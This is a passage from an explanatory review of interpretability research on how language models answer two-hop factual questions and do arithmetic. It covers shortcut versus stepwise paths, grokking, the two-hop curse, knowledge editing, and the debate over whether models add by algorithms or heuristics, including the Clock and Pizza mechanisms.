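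The causal results show what changes a model's reliance on each path when it already has both. The correlations address why models usually rely on each path as much as they do. The evidence on geometry, for example, is correlational. If a shift that fits well makes a model skip the intermediate step, the fit should also predict how visible the intermediate result is across examples of a single task. Adding 100 and doubling would be a suitable task, because its examples vary widely in visibility while their answers are all the same kind of number. A stronger test would alter some input vectors so that the shift fits them better or worse, then check whether the intermediate result fades or returns.

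## Why does training produce both paths, and what happens when a fact changes?

Several groups have trained models on invented facts to study how the two paths arise, because comparing questions inside a finished model cannot show this. With invented facts, the groups know exactly which facts appeared alone in training and which appeared already combined.

### Memorising before chaining

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on a made-up world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which gave the researchers 40,000 single facts to chain into two-hop facts. Every entity and relation was one token, so a two-hop question consisted of one token for the starting entity and two for the relations.

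The researchers trained the model on all the single facts and some of the two-hop facts, then tested it on two-hop facts it had never seen. After about 14,000 steps it answered more than 99 per cent of the training questions correctly, but it had never got more than 9.2 per cent of the unseen ones right. They kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps the model answered nearly all the unseen questions correctly too. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking, and it also happened in the small network that learned modular addition.

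Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to find a stepwise path in the finished model. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and hold the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The later layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the second fact.

They then examined copies of the model saved during training. When the model had only just memorised its training questions, the bridge entity, which is the result of the first hop, was already easy to read in layer 5, but patching the vector there had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly over the rest of training, as the second lookup developed in the upper layers. The researchers conclude that at that early stage the model was very likely using a shortcut that linked the whole question directly to the answer.

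They explain the change by how much each method has to store. A model that memorises must store the 40,000 single facts and, in their main example, about 273,600 two-hop facts. A model that chains facts stores the single facts once in the lower layers and at most once more in the upper layers, so no more than 80,000 in all. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training includes weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, which favours the method that stores less.

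If this is right, the change should come earlier when the training data contain more two-hop facts for each single fact, and it did. With a ratio of 18 instead of 7.2, the model answered 96.7 per cent of the unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training questions. Stronger weight decay also made the change come earlier. Making the dataset larger at a fixed ratio did not change the pattern.

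The change is gradual, so the model probably has both paths for a long stretch of training, and stopping partway would leave both in place. This may be one reason large models have the two paths, although not every skill develops this way. For arithmetic, researchers found no sign of such a change in the Pythia 6.9B checkpoints they could examine.

### Facts that never served as a second hop

Wang and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the single facts out of every two-hop training example. The model learned these facts on their own as well as the others, but its accuracy on two-hop questions made from them was still zero after 2 million steps. The stepwise path suggests that this happened because training led the upper layers to store a fact only if it served as a second hop. A fact seen only on its own would be in the lower layers, and the forward pass cannot return to them after finding the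 bridge entity.

The same kind of network did not have this problem with comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. It looks up both ages at once in the lower layers and compares them in the upper ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact. It answered correctly even about people whose ages had not appeared in any comparison during training. The difficulty with two-hop questions therefore comes from having to look up one fact after another.

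In the failed two-hop questions, both facts came from the group left out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment, varying the two hops separately. In the table, "combined" means the fact appeared in two-hop training examples, and "alone" means the model saw it only as a single fact.

| First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with shared layers |
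|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Alone | Combined | Improves later, partly | 97% |
| Combined | Alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Alone | Alone | Near chance | 84% |

Only the second-hop fact has to have appeared in combination during training. To find out why the first-hop fact doesn't, Zhang and colleagues took the vector for the bridge entity from an unrelated single fact whose answer was that entity and put it into a two-hop question. Early in training, this usually made the model answer wrongly. Later the model still answered correctly, first with vectors from facts that had appeared in combination and then with vectors from facts that hadn't. Accuracy on the matching test questions rose at about the same times. The model had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, so it could combine a new first-hop fact with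 a second hop it had already learned.

The upper layers get no practice at fetching a fact that the model has seen only on its own. When the model answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into a score for the right word. A simple linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced that conversion almost perfectly. It did clearly worse on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to fetch a second fact.

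The last column of the table gives the results when Zhang and colleagues gave the bottom four and top four layers the same weights and ran the network through them twice, which makes a fact learned once available for either hop. Back attention does something similar in a trained model. When sentences about real entities replaced the symbols, accuracy fell to 79 and 66 per cent in the two rows where the second-hop fact was seen only on its own, still far above chance. A version built like Llama scored 74 and 62 per cent on the same sentences.

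### The two-hop curse

A similar failure appears in much larger models that have already learned from ordinary text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new examples, to teach Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o invented facts about married couples. For example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. There were 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 different wordings for each question. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) with its answer. The training left out the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs, and these questions were the test.

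The models recalled the single facts and could usually answer the two-hop question if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose output probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct answer about the same probability as an answer taken from a different question. Researchers call this failure the two-hop curse.

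Two attempts to fix the problem failed. The researchers first suspected that models might store the two facts in the wrong order, so they trained only the lower layers on first-hop facts and only the layers above them on second-hop facts. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. Order could hardly have been the whole problem, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the questions should have had the right order by luck. The researchers also rewarded Llama 3 for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. It learned to do so on the training questions but did not do so on new ones.

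Putting both facts about Russ and Hay in the same training document did work. Llama 3 could then answer some of the two-hop questions directly, although the accuracy gain shrank when the researchers put certain distracting text between the facts. They count this as a success at reasoning without written steps, but their explanation points to a shortcut. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, training makes one directly predictive of the other, so the link through Hay is no longer needed. A model can therefore learn a shortcut to a compound fact that no sentence stated.

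The better evidence for a stepwise path comes from pairs in which only the first fact is invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala, but nothing in the training text could have linked her to him directly. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama 3 answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew the second fact only about 65 per cent of the time, which limited its possible score.

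The researchers found this success surprising and did not explain it, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason. Facts about Scala have probably served as second hops many times in ordinary text, such as sentences about a project's language or a company's tools. The invented fact about Hay's birthplace had served as a second hop in at most a handful of training questions, and never for the 243 test pairs. If so, the Scala questions belong in the second row of the table and the married couples in the last.

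### An output that must also be an input

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also offers a hypothesis about why two-hop reasoning fails at the bridge entity. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, "Hay" is an output, and training shapes a vector that gives the word a high score. When it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input, a word in the prompt that later layers use to look up the birthplace. The output and input vectors need not be alike. A two-hop question requires the model to use the vector from the first lookup as the starting point for the second, which it has never had to do. Writing out the steps removes the problem because the model prints "Hay" and then reads it like any other word.

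Zhang and colleagues found direct signs of such a mismatch in their small model. They compared the layer-5 vector for the bridge entity with the first-layer vector for the same entity when it appears as a word in the question. The cosine similarity was about zero in the ordinary transformer, as it would be for unrelated vectors, and 0.81 in the version with shared layers.

The hypothesis would also explain why the attempt to store facts in the right order failed. Training the upper layers on "Hay was born in Showing" taught them to respond to Hay as a word in the prompt, but not as the result of an earlier step. Another possible explanation, which the researchers raise, is that their training data may have included too few two-hop questions per bridge entity for training to favor chaining, given what Wang and colleagues found about the ratio.

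### Exposure during pretraining

The curse might come from fine-tuning, which adds a small number of facts late in training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by controlling what a model read from the beginning. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, each with a birthday, university, employer and other details, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained GPT-2 Small on these texts and tested it on questions such as when a person's closest friend was born.

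All the people had ordinary biographies. For one group, the researchers also added texts that combined two facts, and they tried nine versions of these additions. Nobody in the second group appeared in such a text, and their friends and enemies all belonged to the second group too. After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested it on the rest.

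| Added training text | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Combined facts in sentences, bridge person named | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences, bridge person not named | 54% | 1% |
| Combined facts in a database-like format, bridge person not named | 71% | 1% |
| Mixture of all four kinds of combined text | 76% | 1% |

For the second group, accuracy stayed at chance in all nine versions. In the mixture, the model still recalled 82 per cent of the single facts about these people, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failure. Models six times as large did no better, at least without the added texts, and a model built like Llama gave similar results. Texts that spelled out the middle step did not teach the model to take that step without writing it out.

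Karmim and colleagues call exposure to combined facts necessary for reasoning in steps, but their data could have a simpler explanation, which they partly accept. The added texts state combined facts about the people in the first group, so the model could have stored many of the answers whole and learned from fine-tuning only how to respond to the questions. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 per cent, though a reusable way of chaining facts should have raised it. If so, the 76 per cent measures how well a shortcut works, and the experiment does not show that a stepwise path formed for either group. It also cannot show which hop mattered, because people in the second group had friends only within that group. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that questions about a person in the second group with a friend in the first might have been easier, provided the model had learned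 to chain facts at all.

These studies suggest that a shortcut requires the starting entity and the answer to appear together in the training text, either in a stated compound fact or merely in the same document. A stepwise path seems to require text that uses the second fact as a second step elsewhere, and enough combinations of facts that chaining is more efficient than memorising them. Ordinary text probably contains such combinations more often for countries than for years, which would fit the SOCRATES results.

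### One edit through both paths

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question and keeps its other answers. Editing the first hop can show which path determines the model's answer, because the stepwise path uses the edited fact and the shortcut does not.

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it answers "California" when asked which state Dallas is in, then asks it the two-hop question, what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. As in the earlier made-up example, the stepwise path adds 3 points to the capital of whichever state it retrieves, and the shortcut adds 2 points to "Austin".

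| Situation | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | Austin |
| The edit reaches the stepwise path | 2 | 3 | Sacramento |
| The same, but the shortcut adds 4 points | 4 | 3 | Austin |
| The model says "California" when asked, but its middle layers still represent Texas | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 | Austin |

If the model gives the new answer, the stepwise path was stronger, though the shortcut may still be there, as in the second row. If the old and new answers were the only candidates there, "Austin" would still have a probability of about 27 per cent. The old answer alone doesn't show which path produced it. In the third row the shortcut is stronger, but in the last row the model takes the stepwise path and starts from the wrong state.

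### Old answers after an edit

Ju, Chen and colleagues used edits in this way on GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024). In their example, a model links the next Olympic Games directly with Asia. After an edit moves the Games from Japan to France, the model may still answer "Asia" when asked for the continent.

The researchers took 3,000 chains of two, three or four facts, edited one or more facts in each with three editing methods, and asked the full question in three wordings. They counted an old answer as a shortcut failure only if the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly after the edits. The table shows the percentage of chains for which at least one wording produced each result. A chain can appear in more than one column. The table leaves out chains where a single-hop edit failed.

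| Model and editing method | New answer | Old answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.0 | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 8.9 | 14.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.0 | 19.2 | 51.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEND | 20.0 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 12.2 | 24.1 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 12.6 | 21.6 | 53.7 |

In five of the six rows, old answers are more common than new ones. Under the test's assumptions, this means the shortcut determined the answer more often than the stepwise path did. But the most common result was some other wrong answer, so the edits seem to have disrupted the models more than they redirected them to the new answer.

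Ju and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the source of the shortcuts. In more than two-thirds of the chains, the starting entity and the final answer appeared together in at least one paragraph. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, which could let a model name the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without identifying the person. Chains for which the model gave the old answer in all three wordings had higher co-occurrence counts on average, as expected if it used shortcuts. But frequent pairs also involve better-known entities, and new answers were also more common on chains with more than ten co-occurrences.

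In another experiment, they tried to delete the shortcuts. For chains with more than ten co-occurrences, they found the neurons that contributed most to the original answer under all three wordings and set them to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B edited with ROME, old answers fell from 32.1 to 25.4 per cent of the chains, but new answers rose only from 17.7 to 19.2 per cent. With MEND, new answers became slightly rarer. The procedure selects neurons that matter for the answer, whichever path they belong to, so it may have damaged the stepwise path as well as the shortcut.

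### Facts a model can state but not use

The pattern in the last row of the Dallas table, where the model outputs "California" but still works with Texas, is common. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 two-hop questions in which the first hop had been edited and the second had not. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact and six paraphrases, the models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The table below shows the percentage of two-hop questions they answered correctly.

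| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any edit | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After CaKE, which adds practice questions | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| After LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71 | 62 | 63 |

Shi then looked at the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country where gelato originated". In Qwen2.5, the second hop reads this vector until about layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the vector was closer to the model's representation of the new entity than of the old one in only 38 per cent of the questions after fine-tuning, up from 23 per cent before. When Shi taught the model that gelato comes from Portugal and asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin, the model answered "Rome". Ju and colleagues would have counted that answer as a shortcut failure, but the model may well have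 reached it through Italy.

A patching test supports this reading. Shi replaced the vector at the bridge phrase with the original model's vector for the new entity's name, taken from a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the editing method, to about 55 per cent. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. So the second hop still worked, but the edit had left it with the wrong input.

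LEGIBLE builds this into training. Besides teaching the model to state the new fact, it penalises

distance = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²,

where h is the edited model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of origin of gelato", and e is the original model's vector at the end of "This is about Portugal". A further penalty holds the vectors for other foods in place. The method uses no two-hop questions in training, and accuracy rose above what the models had achieved with their original facts.

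Shi also tested the hypothesis that the bridge must serve as both an output and an input, by changing only the target e. Across the three models, accuracy was 22 to 23 per cent with the vector that makes the model say the entity's name, and 25 to 27 per cent with the vector for the name as a raw input word. Only the vector that results from reading the name in a sentence worked. The hypothesis therefore seems right that saying an entity and using it require different vectors, but the vector needed for using it is not that of the raw input word.

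These results weaken the case for treating every old answer as a shortcut, but they don't show how many are. The two studies used different models, editing methods and mixes of questions, and LEGIBLE may itself weaken shortcuts. It pushes the whole vector at the bridge phrase towards "Portugal", which could remove traces of gelato that a direct link to "Rome" would need. It also has side effects on other facts. After an edit, the models still correctly answered only 46 to 66 per cent of the questions they had previously got right about other subjects of the same relation, though ordinary fine-tuning preserved even fewer.

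The editing method also matters because it may miss a copy of the fact. Shi tested AlphaEdit, which, like ROME and MEMIT, writes a fact into the early layers where the model processes its subject. When Shi edited the first hop, whose subject the question names, the model gave the new answer in 30 to 58 per cent of cases. When Shi edited only the second hop, whose subject is the unnamed bridge entity, the figure fell to between 6 and 12 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each hop, as Wang and colleagues found, and the edit changes only the copy for the first. In chains where Ju and colleagues edited a later hop, some old answers may have come from the copy that the edit missed.

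A better test would check the bridge vector after each edit and count an old answer as a shortcut only if the vector already represents the new entity. Shi's data allow a rough version of this test. With ordinary fine-tuning, CaKE and one similar method, the models correctly answered 36 to 45 per cent of the questions whose bridge vector mostly matched the new entity, and 14 to 24 per cent of the others. Shortcuts could account for some of the failures where the vector mostly matched, but the original models also missed about half of their chains without any edit.

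### From small models to large ones

The invented worlds leave out most of what makes shortcuts easy in practice. When relations lead to random entities, no fixed shift can turn inputs into answers, as one may for films and birth years, and guessing popular answers doesn't help. The only shortcut left is to memorise each compound fact, which is inefficient, so training pushes a small model towards chaining more strongly than ordinary text would. The ratio of two-hop to single facts that tipped Wang and colleagues' model is a poor guide to the tipping point for a large model, and nobody knows the ratio in real training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also notes that companies don't train their best models for so long on such small datasets.

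The finding about layers carries over better to large models, because their forward pass also runs only from lower layers to higher ones. The gains from back-patching and back attention in pretrained models support this finding. Larger versions of LLaMA-2 were better at the first hop but not the second, which Wang and colleagues think their circuit could explain.

Models can also state facts they learned from ordinary text without being able to use them. Shi took facts that Qwen2.5 already knew and wrote them into the model again with LEGIBLE, adding no information. Accuracy rose from 75 to 89 per cent on two-hop questions where the model knew both facts and the second hop had not appeared in this training. Rewriting the same facts by ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered accuracy to 57 per cent. Some facts learned from ordinary text therefore seem to be in a form that the model can repeat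 but not use in further reasoning. The gelato question suggests that fine-tuning makes this worse.

Size alone has not removed the problem in these experiments. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 30 per cent of Shi's questions correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter version only 38 per cent. GPT-4o failed on the invented couples, as the smaller models did. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these studies covers the most capable models of 2026. Karmim and colleagues also note that large models are trained on long documents in which related facts often occur together, which might take the place of explicitly combined facts. Their design could not address this. If so, the experiment with Russ and Hay suggests that some of what large models learn from these documents will be shortcuts.

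## Is "algorithm or heuristic" a false choice?

One model can have both a shortcut and a stepwise path to the same answer, but researchers who study arithmetic have tended to ask which single kind of method a model uses. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts their studies into those that offer "algorithmic evidence", such as the Clock algorithm or separate components for adding columns and carrying, and those that offer "heuristic evidence", chiefly the bag of heuristics. Other researchers resist this choice because they find several mechanisms running together.

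Someone who rejects the choice could be making any of three claims:

- One model contains both algorithms and heuristics.
- One answer draws on both.
- The distinction between an algorithm and a heuristic is confused.

These claims need different evidence. A model could add by an exact procedure and guess birth years by a rule of thumb without ever combining the two in one answer. Anyone who says an answer mixes algorithms and heuristics must be able to tell them apart, so evidence of mixing counts against the claim that the distinction is confused.

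### The two camps

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether models add by a general procedure, such as column addition, or by memorising sums from their training data. They argue that models do something in between, memorising many small rules that each cover many sums and combining them in no particular order to produce the answer. They contrast the models' mistakes with the reliability that an algorithm should have in theory, and suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture.

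Kantamneni and Tegmark reach nearly the opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They see the Clock as striking evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn complex mathematical algorithms. They argue mainly that a model that builds the sum's helix from the helices for the two numbers is doing what the Clock does. But they concede that the Clock may be only one of several methods in the same model.

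A model's mistakes alone don't show whether it uses an algorithm or heuristics. On two-digit sums, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia 6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. If any mistake ruled out an algorithm, none of these models could be using the Clock algorithm. But a person who forgets to carry a 1 is still doing column addition. It is more useful to ask whether a model fails because no rule covers the sum or because it applies the right rules too weakly.

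Nikankin and colleagues found that plenty of rules applied to the sums the model got wrong, but that those rules gave slightly less support. This suggests that the model applied its rules too weakly, though a complete procedure running with some noise could produce the same pattern. On the other hand, all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models struggled with larger numbers, although adding two angles is no harder when the numbers are large. Larger numbers may be rarer in training text, which would leave the rules that cover them weaker, or the models may represent their size less precisely.

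### Several mechanisms at once

Ameisen and colleagues describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku as several intermediate heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program". The whole answer appears late, but this is weak evidence against an algorithm, because column addition doesn't produce the whole answer until the last column either. The chain from the two numbers through lookup-table features to the sum also has more structure than an unordered bag of rules.

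Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models use "a mix of compositional and idiomatic processing". The processing varies mostly from task to task. Opposites go through an English word, while film questions apparently skip the director. This is better evidence that one model contains both kinds of mechanism than that a single answer involves both. They suggest that training determines which functions a model treats as basic units. The model would apply those directly and work in steps only for functions that its word vectors represent poorly.

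They would expect the stepwise mechanism to generalise better. A model that has learned f, g and h separately could combine f with h even if it had only ever seen f combined with g. But they did not test this, so their results show that the two mechanisms look different inside the model, but not whether they behave differently on new questions.

There is less evidence that a model uses both an algorithm and a heuristic for the same answer. The Dallas prompt involves two routes, but the stepwise route relies on memorised facts, so it is not a complete algorithm for finding capitals. In the addition graph, the partial rules work together, and there is no separate exact procedure. The best example is probably closing parentheses, where faulty mechanisms outweighed reliable ones until researchers amplified the latter. The syllogism circuit is another example, because attention heads that carry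 general knowledge also influenced its answers.

None of these experiments directly tests whether the distinction between algorithm and heuristic is confused, which is partly a question about concepts. A mechanism that seems to be both at once would be a relevant case.

### The argument for polyphony

Queloz and Beckmann make the most developed philosophical case that models work through many mechanisms at once. They call this polyphony, after the literary critic Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They compare a model to a jury that works in relays. Each day a new panel reads the notes on a shared table and adds its own, and the last panel must give one verdict. The table stands for the residual stream.

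Their question is whether a model understands what it is doing. The argument has six steps:

1. People who use a model have to decide whether to trust a particular answer. A doctor with an unusual case can't settle this from a score of 95 per cent on a medical test, because two models can earn the same score in different ways. Nor can she simply look up how the model did on similar cases, since she would need to understand the disease to know which cases are similar.
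2. She therefore needs to know something about the process inside the model. Calling it "pattern-matching" doesn't help, because some pattern-matching follows the causes of a disease and some follows superficial cues. Any vocabulary that captures this difference ends up doing the work of the word "understanding".
3. A process is sound, to some degree, if its internal states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task and its steps make use of that correspondence. It would then give reliable answers over a stated range of cases, provided that it controlled the output.
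4. People usually assume that understanding has a single home. We expect someone who can explain a procedure to be able to carry it out and to notice errors in it.
5. Language models don't fit this assumption. Several features can represent one concept, several paths can lead to one answer, and several circuits can each be enough for one task.
6. A model therefore understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from some sound process that the case has activated, that the model has applied correctly and that controls the output. The process may consist of many parts, and it need not be the same one every time.

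Step 5 describes two kinds of polyphony. In the "compositional" kind, no single contribution is enough, as when a model finds 36+59 by combining the last digit of the sum with its rough size. In the "realisational" kind, different circuits can each perform the task, so one can take over if another fails. A model can have both kinds.

A model may use one sound circuit for some cases of a task and a different one for others. Researchers who have found only the first might wrongly conclude that the model is just guessing whenever that circuit is inactive, a mistake Queloz and Beckmann call the localisation fallacy. The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude that no sound process produced an answer because a crude rule contributed to it. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. But in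 Claude 3.5 Haiku, an equally crude estimate that a sum is somewhere near 92 helps single out the correct answer, 95.

The second fallacy is relevant to the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues show that the important neurons follow partial rules. This implies that the model has no algorithm only if the rules together also fail to determine the answers to some sums.

Queloz and Beckmann also argue that neither success nor failure shows what a model contains. One of their examples comes from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4o could correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to follow it. When asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", although it could recognise that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model clearly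 has some grasp of the rule, and that its behaviour can't show whether the mechanism for applying the rule is missing, inactive, misapplied or overruled.

Their argument supports the claims about mixing, and it depends on the distinction between sound and unsound processes, which some critics want to drop. Without that distinction, the argument would give no reason to fault the model that judged film reviews by the actors' names.

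The argument is weaker in three places. The evidence that separate circuits can each do a whole task comes largely from GPT-2, and removing one of those circuits did far more damage than it should have if another could fully replace it. For addition, showing that two paths cooperate on 36+59 doesn't show how many other sums they get right, so it doesn't establish that they are sound over a range. The definition also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks understanding, because after any failure one can suppose that a sound process exists but was outweighed by others. That claim becomes testable only when someone finds the process and strengthens it, as happened with the parentheses.

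Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Queloz and Beckmann reply that if small models can form sound processes, larger ones should be able to as well, and cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better. This makes it plausible that the most capable models contain such processes, but not that their answers usually come from them.

### Why the difference matters on unfamiliar inputs

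The best reason to keep the distinction is that it helps predict how a model will handle inputs unlike those in its training. A stored answer doesn't help with a new question. A heuristic still applies its rule where the rule no longer holds, so it errs in a particular direction. An algorithm should work across its whole domain.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) describes 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses both for plain sums and for questions about months. If these neurons add in general, the model should also get an unusual combination such as "11 months after November" right, provided that it converts correctly between months and numbers. A set of memorised facts about months might not cover that question. The paper limits its conclusion to this model and to addition questions about months, weekdays and hours.

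Heuristics and algorithms can produce different errors on plain sums. Suppose a model gets the size of a sum from range rules and the last digit from remainder rules. In a range that rarely appeared in training, it should get the size wrong and the last digit right. A model that added digit by digit and carried correctly should get both right. Researchers can test this from the model's answers alone, although the results would only show how the model behaves in the range they chose.

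### Partial rules that cover every case

Small networks provide a clearer test of whether a combination of heuristics can amount to an algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to do addition that wraps around to 0 at 59. The networks placed the numbers around circles. Those with ordinary attention added the angles of the two numbers, a procedure called the Clock. Those whose attention the researchers held constant used a different procedure, called the Pizza.

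The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the "slice" of the circle that contains the midpoint.

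The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c on one circle show the difference:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero when a and b are opposite each other, so every candidate gets the same score.

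Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only one circle in each network's number vectors. The Pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and its accuracy was zero for certain differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4 per cent. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in that network's single-circle scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

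A single Pizza circle is a heuristic because it works for some pairs of numbers and fails for others. Circles that turn at different speeds fail on different pairs, so they can make up for each other's failures. Two numbers 29 apart are almost opposite each other on a circle that goes round once in 59 steps, where the extra factor is only 0.03. On a circle that turns twice as fast, they almost coincide, and the factor is 0.999. Zhong and colleagues describe this as running several versions of an algorithm in parallel to correct errors.

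Their networks are therefore a precedent for one answer depending on several imperfect mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes in a network's settings can switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks run more than one. But these networks are tiny and learned a single task. They also contained extra circles that handled the input pairs on which the main circles were weak, but these contributed little to the final answer. Zhong and colleagues guess that the extra circles grew early in training to compensate for those weaknesses, and that weight decay later made them unimportant. So a mechanism that looks like a useful second path may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

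*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general account of how partial rules can cover every case. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Because 7 and 13 share no factors and multiply to 91, each possible pair of remainders matches exactly one number below 91.

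In their theory, trained networks use an approximate version of this method. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle and include the right answer. Circles with different speeds produce different groups, and only the right answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number at which addition starts over. For an idealised network, their formula implies that five circles with random speeds give the right answer at least a 90 per cent chance of leading every other answer by more than a tenth of its score when addition starts over at 59. By the same formula, nine circles are enough when it starts over at 5,900.

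A combination like this meets the definition of an algorithm because it works for every input in its domain, even though each of its parts is only a heuristic. This is the strongest support for calling the choice false, but it applies only to questions about the parts. Whether the whole combination is an algorithm depends on whether its rules cover every case, which researchers can check. For the addition rules in Llama 3.1 8B, the score of 98.0 per cent on two-digit sums suggests that coverage is nearly complete.

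Whether a method is an algorithm or a heuristic also depends on the domain. The two rules are an algorithm for numbers below 91 but only a heuristic for numbers up to 181, where they can leave two candidates. For example, 10 and 101 leave the same remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. Column addition has no such limit. Two models could be equally accurate on every two-digit sum, one because it adds in columns and the other because its partial rules are enough in that range, but they would differ on larger numbers.

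A complete table of sums would also meet the definition for the numbers it lists. To tell the table from an algorithm, researchers have to test the model on sums held out of its training. In the experiments with invented facts, such a test showed that the same stepwise path generalized across second-hop facts that training had combined with others but failed for the rest. So neither "algorithm" nor "heuristic" describes the path unless the range of facts is also given.

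### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Part of the dispute comes from the level at which researchers describe a model. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all of a point's neighbours, then all of their neighbours. One program may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue, so their compiled code will differ even though both follow the same strategy. McCracken and colleagues likewise see the Clock and the Pizza as different implementations of one abstract algorithm.

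Something similar seems to apply to addition in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total, with a formula that combined straight lines with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, they kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues had described important neurons in the same model as rules about ranges and remainders.

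Both descriptions can be true of a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks when the sum ends in 5, and the neuron is active only when the wave is above half its peak height. The wave's height is 1 at the peak, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for sums ending in 3 or 7. One researcher would say that the neuron reads a circle with a period of 10, and another that it follows the rule "the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6".

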